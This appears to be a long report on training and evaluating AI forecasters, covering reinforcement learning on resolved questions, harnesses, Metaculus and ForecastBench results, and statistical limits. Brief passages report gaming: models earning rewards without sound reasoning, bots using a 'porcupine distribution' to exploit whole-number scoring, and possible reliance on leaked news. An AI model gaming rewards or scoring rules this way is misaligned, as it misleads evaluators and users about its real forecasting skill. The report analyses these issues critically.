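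## What training for forecasting improves

Developers can't see the answers to live forecasting questions, but they can train the model on questions that have already resolved, or improve the harness that finds evidence and combines forecasts. A higher score reflects better forecasting if the system also predicts many kinds of new events better, but it overstates the improvement if the system has only learned patterns specific to one set of questions.

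### How models learn from resolved questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a resolved question and pick a random date between its opening and its scheduled close.
2. Collect news headlines from before that date and give them to the model with the question.
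3. Have the model reason about the question and state a probability, several times over.
4. Reward each forecast with its negative Brier score, −(f − o)², so that smaller errors earn more.
5. Adjust the model to make the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely.

Suppose the model makes four forecasts for one question. The table shows how far each forecast's reward is above or below the average of the four. That difference determines how strongly the update favors the forecast.

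| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average, if 70% of such events happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.34 | +0.26 | −0.16 |
| 40% | −0.06 | +0.14 | 0.00 |
| 60% | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| 80% | +0.26 | −0.34 | +0.08 |

Training on a single question pushes the model's forecast towards 0% or 100%, depending on the outcome. Over many similar questions where forecasts of 60% and 80% score equally well on average, the model should settle near 70%.

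Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, count this noise among the main obstacles to such training and warn that a model can earn rewards without learning to reason properly. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, include a forecast that fits this warning. Their trained model had to estimate, as of June 11, 2026, the probability that Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. It searched for his position in the 2024 campaign, found an article from before that election, and answered 20%. The question resolved as "no", so the forecast earned an excellent Brier score of 0.04 despite relying on outdated research.

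The way the model is updated also affects how often it makes extreme forecasts. GRPO, a common training algorithm, divides the differences in the table by their spread. When Turtel and colleagues used it without safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, explain the overconfidence mathematically. With the division, training no longer steers the model towards the true probability q(k) of each outcome k, but approximately towards:

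Target = [q(k) / σ(k)] / Σ [q(j) / σ(j)]

Here σ(k) is the spread of the rewards when outcome k occurs, and the sum covers all outcomes. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's forecasts are all close to 80%. The spread of the rewards is then about four times as large when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so the target becomes 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2/4), or 94%.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) warn in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that in practice, training of this kind degrades calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Several studies that left out the division found that calibration improved, so the outcome may depend on such details.

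### How much the forecasts improved

Other teams have varied the questions and the evidence. Chandak, Goel and colleagues used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into short-answer questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025). Ye and colleagues had their model search for its own evidence and make forecasts for each event on several dates. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained a model to make the final forecast from research its system had already collected.

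| Study | Model | Training questions | Test questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 10,000 from Polymarket, 100,000 generated | 1,265 later ones from Polymarket | Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190 |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | About 52,000 from news, 2,000 from Metaculus | 302 from other news outlets, May to August 2025 | Better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B |
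| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events from Polymarket | 230 events, March to May 2026 | Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 |
| Thinking Machines | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 generated | Metaculus tournament, second quarter of 2025 | Metaculus score from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better) |

The scores in different rows aren't comparable. Ye and colleagues, for example, add up the squared errors for every possible outcome of a question, so their Brier scores can reach 2. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771 on their test. Their trained model almost matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.624, but it was less accurate than the crowd.

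The model that Turtel and colleagues trained beat OpenAI's o1, which scored 0.202, but was far behind the market, which scored 0.151. Part of its gain came from taking the median of seven forecasts per question. In a simulation, bets based on its forecasts returned about 10%, almost all of it from questions on which the market was undecided. The forecasts may therefore have contained information that the market price did not reflect.

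However, leaked news could produce the same profit. The headlines came from Exa, the search service whose date filter failed in the ForecastGym experiment described earlier. Turtel and colleagues had another model remove test questions with leaked news, but they describe no such check for the training questions. Their model may have learned to rely on leaks, and any leaks the check missed would then have helped it in the test.

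A model can also beat a leading one without forecasting well. Afifi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and report that it beat Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 later ones, with Brier scores of 0.254 and 0.256 (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than both. Training did increase the share of questions the model answered from 79% to almost all, and it reduced calibration error by 31%. Giving the model the market price helped several times more than any effect of training that the researchers measured.

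Better calibration doesn't necessarily mean better foresight. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about them. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. Her forecasts are more useful and have a better Brier score, but her calibration is worse.

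Ye and colleagues tested how much of their model's improvement came from finding better articles and how much from forecasting better with them. They saved the articles the model found before and after training, then had both versions of the model forecast from each set. Training improved the Brier score from 0.702 to 0.628. Better articles accounted for about 0.016 of that improvement, and turning articles into probabilities more accurately accounted for the other 0.058. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra also forecast slightly better from the trained model's articles, so the improvement in searching wasn't specific to the trained model.

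### Learning about the period instead

A model can also improve by learning what happened during the months its training questions cover. *Pitfalls* gives the example of training a model on who won an election and then on who won the primaries. The first answer helps with the second, so the model is rewarded for recalling it. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but then the model has always been trained on events up to shortly before each question, so it mostly practices short-range forecasts.

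Turtel and colleagues trained their model on each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions made it "learn the future". Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between sorting the questions by date and shuffling them.

The Mantic result is the most exposed to this problem. Its training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, and the test tournament was in the second quarter of 2025. The test questions were new to the model, but training could have taught it about later events that helped answer them. The gain of 7.2 points may therefore overstate the improvement in forecasting. The gain fell to 3 points when the model had neither Mantic's research nor its forecasting tools. This suggests that remembered facts don't explain most of the gain, although they may be more useful when combined with research.

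The other three studies in the table tested their models on events that happened after the training period. Knowledge of the recent past could still help the models predict these events, and using it would be legitimate in a live test, but the advantage would shrink as the knowledge became outdated.

The experiment by Ye and colleagues gives some evidence against this explanation. When they withheld all articles, the original model scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 for giving every outcome the same probability. The trained model scored 0.765, which is hardly better than 0.771. Training seems to have made the model less overconfident when it had no evidence, without teaching it many facts about the events.

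Training on a live stream of questions avoids rewarding a model for already knowing the outcome. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains a model this way, as new outcomes arrive. The paper compares the model's versions from eight consecutive days on the same 500 questions and reports that performance improved. Eight days is too short to show how long the gain lasts.

### What a better harness adds

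Developers can also improve forecasts without changing the model. In Metaculus' FutureEval tournament for spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions. The winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points per question, while the best model with Metaculus' fixed prompt, GPT-5.1, averaged 11.3.

GreeneiBot2's peer score compares it with all the bots in the tournament, while GPT-5.1's peer score of 11.3 compares it only with other models using the fixed prompt. The difference between the scores therefore doesn't measure the value of a harness. The main tournament's ranking is a fairer comparison. For the first time in the series, no fixed-prompt bot reached the top ten, although one had finished first in early 2025.

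Newer models may explain part of the change. Some of the competing developers used GPT-5.4, but none of the 12 best fixed-prompt bots did. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in the first four tournaments, the biggest difference between bots was whether they used a leading model. After the fall 2025 tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 developers and concluded that harness choices matter much more once everyone uses such a model.

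According to its developer, GreeneiBot2 runs several research services in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question, and combines the forecasts from several runs. Metaculus repeats this description but does not claim that any of these features caused the win.

Metaculus also compared developers' survey answers with their bots' scores in the spring tournament. The results below are for about 40 bots.

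| Feature | Correlation with score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 makes the final forecast | +0.42 | 0.007 |
| Checks similar questions or markets | +0.34 | 0.031 |
| Extracts text from web pages | +0.33 | 0.032 |
| More hours of development | +0.32 | 0.039 |
| Pushes forecasts further from 50% | −0.30 | 0.055 |
| Developer tested it on resolved questions | +0.11 | 0.502 |

Metaculus examined 33 features, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, four had p-values below 0.05, where chance alone would produce one or two, so some of the features may be linked to success. They could still be signs of a committed developer rather than causes of success. If checking markets does help, some of the benefit comes from other forecasters, as with the market price shown on ForecastBench.

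Cassi AI has one of the more elaborate systems on ForecastBench. The company told Bastani and colleagues that its system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and gives the final answer. xAI gave its Grok model only the question and its usual search and programming tools, then averaged eight forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ranked systems from both companies as statistically level with superforecasters, so a high score doesn't require a complicated harness.

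### How narrow the questions are

A system can do well on a narrow set of questions without being good at forecasting in general. *Pitfalls* reproduces a breakdown of ForecastBench's original pool of 6,402 questions, of which 3,220 came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and unrest. The other sources were uneven too, with just over half of the 914 Polymarket questions about sports. However, market questions make up half of each test round, so the test has a different mix of questions from the pool.

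Developers have more room to fit a model to the question templates than to the topics. Bastani and colleagues give the example of whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a particular world record on a given date. A developer can fill in the same template with other swimmers and past dates, then look up the answers. Monthly conflict data for 100 countries over ten years would provide 12,000 practice questions from a single template. Training on these questions is a form of training on the test task, and it requires no leaked answers.

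Such practice could change the ranking. In July 2026, Lightning Rod Labs (2026), the company behind the study by Turtel and colleagues, announced that its small model Foresight-v3 had reached fourth place on ForecastBench. The model's overall index was 67.7, compared with 69.3 for the superforecasters. Dataset questions count for half of the overall score, so gaining 3.2 points on them alone would close the gap. There is no public evidence that any team has trained specifically on the templates.

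Whether this would be gaming depends on how readers interpret the score. The questions in every round are about events that nobody has seen, so a model that has practiced on conflict data and then scores better has become better at predicting conflicts. That improvement is useful to anyone who needs such predictions, and it should raise the model's score on a good test. But most readers take the score as a measure of forecasting in general, including elections, court cases and scientific discoveries. For them, the practice would inflate the score unless the improvement carried over to those subjects.

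*Pitfalls* acknowledges that a skewed test can still reward general ability. The image benchmark ImageNet has many dog breeds, but models trained on it learned visual skills that worked on other images. *Pitfalls* argues that there is little comparable evidence for forecasting.

### Whether the gains carry over

More evidence has appeared since *Pitfalls* came out in 2025, mostly on questions from other sources. Ye and colleagues trained their model on Polymarket events and also tested it on 343 questions from FutureX, where its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.528. The test used the same search system and news collection as the training, so only the questions were unfamiliar.

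Chandak and colleagues took their test questions from news outlets they hadn't used for training. On 86 FutureX questions, their model was more accurate than the others they compared, including much larger ones. It also became better calibrated on three tests of knowledge and reasoning that involve no forecasting. The training therefore seems to improve a fairly general ability to judge how far to trust an answer.

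Other gains didn't carry over. Training only on questions with written answers didn't improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 of those to the training. When Ye and colleagues applied the same method to GLM-4.5-Air, its Brier score improved on FutureX but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on their own test, a change within the margin of error. A likely reason for the weak result is that the method trains on articles chosen in advance, and the trained model searched less when it had to find its own.

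Harnesses have had mixed results as well. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench but slightly less accurate than the market on 1,610 harder questions. The average of its forecasts and the market's was more accurate than the market alone, so the system contributed something the market lacked. A bot called cassi, presumably from Cassi AI, came sixth of 173 in the spring FutureEval tournament. That suggests the company's success isn't confined to ForecastBench, although all ten professional forecasters outscored the bot on the 99 questions they had in common.

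Evidence of improvement on unfamiliar topics is weaker. A direct test would leave a whole subject, such as health, out of the training and then measure whether forecasts about it improved. The main experiments in these studies change only the source of the questions, and politics and business appear in nearly every source.

There is also little evidence about long-range forecasts. Chandak and colleagues tested their model on questions running to 2028, but could only check whether its answers were consistent, such as whether the probabilities that an event will and won't happen add up to 100%. Contradictions that a trader could exploit fell by 44%. However, consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy, since someone who gives both outcomes a 50% chance is perfectly consistent.

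Ye and colleagues found that training on several dates per event, rather than one, helped most with forecasts made more than 14 days before the outcome. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 for those forecasts, but by only 0.017 for forecasts made in the last three days. Their whole test covered three months, and the questions that Afifi and colleagues used ran for at most 90 days. None of these studies measured whether training improves the accuracy of forecasts made a year or more ahead.

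## Whether forecasting tests separate the top models

Part of the case for forecasting tests is that the top models score close together on standard benchmarks. A forecasting test has the same problem if its top scores are just as close, even if it is hard to game.

### Models under equal conditions

The fairest comparisons give every model the same questions and the same tools. Metaculus came close to doing this between January and April 2026, when it entered 65 of its own bots in its FutureEval tournament. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the bots generally shared one prompt of about 30 lines, searched for news, made five forecasts per question and submitted a combination of the five. The table gives the bots' average peer scores against each other. "High" marks a setting that makes a model reason for longer.

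| Model | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high | 11.3 | 7.2 to 15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high | 8.9 | 6.4 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 8.6 | 5.1 to 12.1 |
| o3 | 8.5 | 5.2 to 11.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.2 | 3.8 to 10.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, high | 6.9 | 2.8 to 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1, with an optimized prompt | 6.8 | 3.1 to 10.6 |
| o4-mini, high | 6.6 | 2.5 to 10.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.5 | 3.7 to 9.3 |
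| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 2.9 to 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 6.2 | 2.5 to 9.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.9 | 1.8 to 10.0 |

Even the intervals for the first- and twelfth-ranked models overlap. That doesn't prove the two models are equally good, but GPT-5.1's lead of 5.4 points is only about 1.8 standard errors, assuming independent errors. The evidence that it is better is weaker still because GPT-5.1 ranked first among 65 bots, and the top scorer among so many probably had some luck. Metaculus is reluctant to call GPT-5.1 the best model. The top ten bots in the full tournament, which includes bots from outside developers, were also too close to separate.

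The tournament did show a clear difference between reasoning settings. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. If the setting made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, although the comparisons aren't fully independent because they use the same questions. GPT-5.1 gained 6.8 points from the higher setting, more than the gap between first and twelfth place.

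In Metaculus' test, some models could still have scored higher because they got better search results. Tao and colleagues removed this difference in ForecastGym by giving four models the same stored search results for 144 prediction-market questions. The scores below are for each model's last forecast before the event.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Forecasts on the correct side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
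| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.220 | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | 59.7% |
| Market price | 0.176 | 71.9% |

The differences among the first three models are not significant. Only Claude Sonnet 5 is clearly behind, mainly because it was too confident that unlikely events would not happen. Events it gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time.

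The choice of search service mattered more than the choice of model. Gemini scored 0.212 with results from Parallel and 0.255 with results from Serper, a difference of 0.043, while the best and worst models differed by 0.027. In a simpler version of the test, Claude Sonnet 5 trailed the other three models when all four read results from Tavily, but almost matched them when all four read results from Exa. A leaderboard on which each team chooses its own search service may therefore partly rank the services. But one poor service accounts for most of the difference between services, and the test didn't include the most capable models of the time.

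In *WorldCup Arena*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) had six models make seven predictions, such as the winner and the exact score, before each of the 104 matches of the 2026 soccer World Cup. The models could search the web and used their highest available reasoning settings. On average they picked the right outcome (win, draw or loss) in 63.9% of matches, while always backing the bookmaker's favorite would have been right in 64.4%.

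Claude Opus 4.8 finished first with 897 points and GLM-5.2 last with 813, out of a possible 1,790. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the 104 matches at random to simulate other tournaments, Claude came first only 54% of the time. The winner also depended on how they added up the points. Claude won under three of five methods, GPT-5.5 won under one that counted each day equally, and ByteDance's Seed model won the second half of the tournament.

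A separate study, *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), asked four models for probabilities. All four had the same favorite in 92% of matches. Their accuracy ranged from 65.4% to 68.3%, a difference of three matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. This study used match odds to identify the betting favorites, while Wang and Bian's team used a handicap line. Picking the favorite by match odds was right in 68.3% of matches, more often than any of the six models in the first study.

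Wang and colleagues suggest that the models converge because nobody trained them to predict soccer, and their skill is a by-product of similar general training. A simpler explanation is that they all rely on the odds. Ding and colleagues found that each model's probabilities for the first-listed team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. Gemini mentioned the market in only 12% of its forecasts, yet its probabilities were still close to the market's. It may have reached similar conclusions from team news, or used the odds without mentioning them.

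### Progress against human forecasters

Forecasting tests have been better at measuring AI's progress than at separating the latest models. Metaculus compares the combined forecast of ten leading bots with that of ten professionals on the same questions. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
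| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | Not significant (p = 0.94) |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 41% instead of 50%. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1%. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be due to chance, but, as Wilson notes, the further change in the summer is not significant.

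Individually, the professionals still did better than the bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had only 90 minutes.

On some numerical questions, the bots had an advantage unrelated to judgement. When the answer has to be a whole number, a bot can raise its score by putting all its probability on whole numbers and none on the values between them, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". People can't easily do the same because they have to draw their forecasts on a screen. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it discovers the problem. In spring, the bot team led only on numerical questions, by 3.5 points, but there were just 27 of them, and it is unknown how much, if at all, this trick still contributed to the lead.

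AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI came third. In September, AI systems took first and second place in the summer contest, the first time an AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

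de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, wrote in August, when bots held five of the top ten places, that such contests are closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests. He works with Preseen, the AI company that came third in spring, so he had no obvious reason to play down the results. He attributes much of the bots' success to their capacity for research. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. That is a real advantage in forecasting, even if it isn't what people usually mean by judgement.

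ForecastBench shows similar progress. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5, the best model, scored slightly worse at 0.101 (lower is better). They projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI probably already had. The superforecasters still ranked first overall, but their lead over several AI systems was not statistically significant (p = 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind).

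A p-value of 0.14 means that if the two forecasters were equally good, a lead at least this large would arise by chance 14% of the time. This is weak evidence of a difference, but it isn't evidence that the two are equal, because a test with few questions would rarely find a significant difference even if one forecaster were better. The institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 human forecasts becomes less reliable over time and that the results may change as more questions resolve.

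*AI forecasting in 2026* describes an earlier result that also gives reason for caution. An AI system scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, and a human crowd scored 0.0952. The system was ahead only after its probabilities were adjusted. The crowd's forecasts were not adjusted, and the result did not hold up in an informal check on other questions.

### The age of the human forecasts

Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench compares human forecasts from July 2024 with those of AI systems that keep improving. It adds that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that forecasting teams beat individuals. No results from the new human round planned for autumn 2026 seem to have come out by early December.

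Comparing today's AI systems with superforecasters' 2024 forecasts could favor either side. If superforecasters have improved since then, perhaps by using AI themselves, ForecastBench underestimates them. But its market score measures how far each forecaster beats the market at the time, so if markets have become more accurate since 2024, they were easier for the superforecasters to beat than they are for today's AI systems.

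The comparison may also favor people. A commenter on the post by Bastani and colleagues pointed out that it compares a single model with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. This objection applies less to Cassi AI, whose system combines several models.

FutureEval avoids the problem of old forecasts because its professionals make new ones each season. In July, Good Judgment cited these contests as evidence that professionals beat AI "by a large margin". The spring and summer 2026 results no longer support this. They don't settle whether superforecasters still beat AI, since superforecasters are different people answering different questions. But they make it less likely that the age of the human forecasts explains the near-tie on ForecastBench.

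### How many questions a ranking needs

The spring comparison between bots and professionals had a margin of error of about 3.6 points on 99 questions. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to 1 point would take about 99 × 3.6², or 1,300 questions. At about 100 shared questions per season and three seasons a year, that would take more than four years. Confirming a lead as small as the summer's 0.26 points would take roughly 19,000 questions.

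Separating individual models is just as slow. GPT-5.1 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 2.4 points in the fixed-prompt table. If that is the true difference and their errors are independent, the lead would become significant after about 1,250 questions, or four tournaments. In the first World Cup study, Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 22 points in the match predictions. That lead would take about 1,100 matches, or more than ten World Cups, to become significant.

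These numbers are so large because the better forecast often gets the worse score on a single question. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and forecaster A says 75% while forecaster B says 80%. A is closer to the true probability, but B gets the better Brier score whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. A scores better only on average over many questions.

The problem gets worse as forecasters improve. In the table, every event has a 70% chance of happening, both forecasters always overestimate that chance, and B's error is twice A's. The last column shows how many unrelated questions it takes for A's expected lead to reach 1.96 standard errors.

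| A's error | B's error | A's expected lead (Brier score) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20 points | 0.03 | 36 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0075 | 140 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0012 | 900 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0003 | 3,600 |

If forecaster A is twice as accurate as forecaster B and both halve their errors, A is still twice as accurate, but the test needs four times as many questions to tell them apart. Two excellent forecasters must give nearly the same probabilities, so their scores will be close however much skill those forecasts required. The designers of a math benchmark, by contrast, can add harder problems that only the better model solves.

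### Saturation or stagnation

Forecasting scores cluster about as tightly as scores on many standard benchmarks. The top five models in Metaculus' fixed-prompt table would have a saturation index of about 0.88, which Akhtar and colleagues, who used the index, classify as high. Whether this is saturation or stagnation depends on how close the models are to the best possible score. Nobody knows that score, because some uncertainty about any event is unavoidable.

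However, the models can't be near the ceiling if another forecaster does much better on the same questions. The ForecastGym results show stagnation, since the market scored 0.176 and the best of the four models scored 0.217 (lower is better). Tao and colleagues used an AI judge to examine the cases where the models were furthest behind the market. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models hadn't seen as to information they had misread. For example, the highest projection of one album's first-week sales in the search results was 46,000, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000.

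Some of the mistakes were simple reasoning errors. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All the models had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so the answer would be yes only if exactly 226 ships passed. Three of them still gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, while the market gave 6%.

The World Cup results look more like saturation. The betting market's Brier score was 0.469, and the four models scored between 0.471 and 0.483. Giving each outcome an equal chance would score 0.667. Bookmakers' odds are very hard to beat, so a better model may have little left to gain.

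ForecastBench and FutureEval are harder to classify. The Forecasting Research Institute argues that ForecastBench isn't saturated, because AI systems may go on to beat superforecasters. That is plausible, but matching the best human forecasters doesn't show how close a ceiling is.

Organizers can spread the scores out somewhat by including more questions that reward thorough research. More than half of the forecasts in ForecastGym were about standard sports bets, on which the models were within 0.004 of the market. Almost all of the gap between the models and the market came from other subjects, such as album sales, review scores and awards.

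### What agreement with other benchmarks means

Models with higher scores on standard benchmarks are generally much better at predicting new events, which we wouldn't expect if those scores came mostly from memorized answers. The original ForecastBench paper found that models with higher Arena ratings, and those trained with more computing power, tended to forecast more accurately. In the ForecastBench-Sim study described earlier, accuracy on simulated events also closely tracked Epoch AI's general index.

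Bastani and colleagues report that forecasting scores improved from 0.131 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 0.101 for GPT-4.5, released two years later. GPT-4.5 copied market prices, which helped its score, but models without access to prices also improved.

This correlation is good evidence against the claim that ordinary benchmark scores are meaningless, but weak evidence against the milder claim that gaming inflates them. If every lab's gaming added 10 points to its benchmark scores, the correlation with forecasting would stay exactly the same, because adding a constant to every score doesn't affect a correlation.

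A correlation across old and new models is also weak evidence that forecasting tests can separate the best current ones. GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ so much that almost any reasonable test would rank them correctly. The leading models' order on a forecasting test can differ considerably from their order on general benchmarks. When Metaculus tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Anthropic's larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet came second and Opus didn't make the top twelve. Opus's general benchmark scores may overstate its ability, the prompt may have suited it badly, or it may have been unlucky. The margins of error are too wide for the forecasting scores to show which of two top models has an inflated benchmark score.

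The correlation may also depend on how researchers measure forecasting skill. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, tested whether models' forecasts in 25 ForecastBench rounds added information to the market price. It found that they added almost none, and that larger models added no more than smaller ones. In the one round with human forecasts available, superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the models. Models on ForecastBench often have no access to news, which may partly explain these results. According to the preprint, one of its main measures is too noisy to rank forecasters.

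### Trading profit as a score

Trading profit avoids one weakness of the other scores, because a trader who agrees with the market price has no reason to trade and earns nothing. To make money, a system has to use information the price doesn't reflect, or act on news faster than other traders.

The controlled results are mostly discouraging. Tao and colleagues simulated a one-dollar bet whenever a model's forecast differed from the market price by more than 5 percentage points. When the models sold at the next forecast, about two days later, they lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar, because prices tended to move further from their forecasts. When they held the bets until the questions settled, they lost 4 to 6 cents per dollar, with margins of error of about 25 cents. When Gemini could see the prices and choose its own trades, it lost 5 cents per dollar, also well within the margin of error.

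Combining the models with the market didn't help either. A forecast that gave the market 80% of the weight scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market's 0.176. *AIA Forecaster*, however, had found that averaging its more elaborate system's forecasts with the market's beat the market alone.

The World Cup produced larger differences in profit. Ding and colleagues let each of their four models bet up to $100 of virtual money per match:

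| Model | Total staked | Profit or loss | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% |

The models differed much more in profit than in accuracy, mainly because they bet differently. They agreed on the most likely outcome in 92% of matches, but Claude bet against the market's favorite 58% of the time and Grok only 5%. Favorites did unusually well in this tournament, and betting $100 on the favorite in every match would have earned $1,041, more than any of the models made. Claude might have come first in a tournament with more upsets.

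Profits also vary a lot by chance. Over 100 equal bets at even odds, luck typically moves the return by about 10 percentage points in either direction, which is as much as Grok's return. Trading profit is therefore an even noisier way to rank models than the Brier score.

Start-ups report far better results. Astral Codex Ten relays claims of turning $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi and of beating the stock market by 25%. In a fair game without fees, a single gambler would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. But if a million people tried, we could expect up to 17 to succeed by luck, and the public would hear mainly from them.

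Such profits may still reflect skill, but not necessarily at forecasting, because a program can also make money by reacting to news within seconds or by buying and selling at slightly different prices. To count as evidence of better forecasts, a trading record would need to include every account the company ran, starting from a date announced in advance, and enough separate bets that a few lucky ones couldn't explain the profit.
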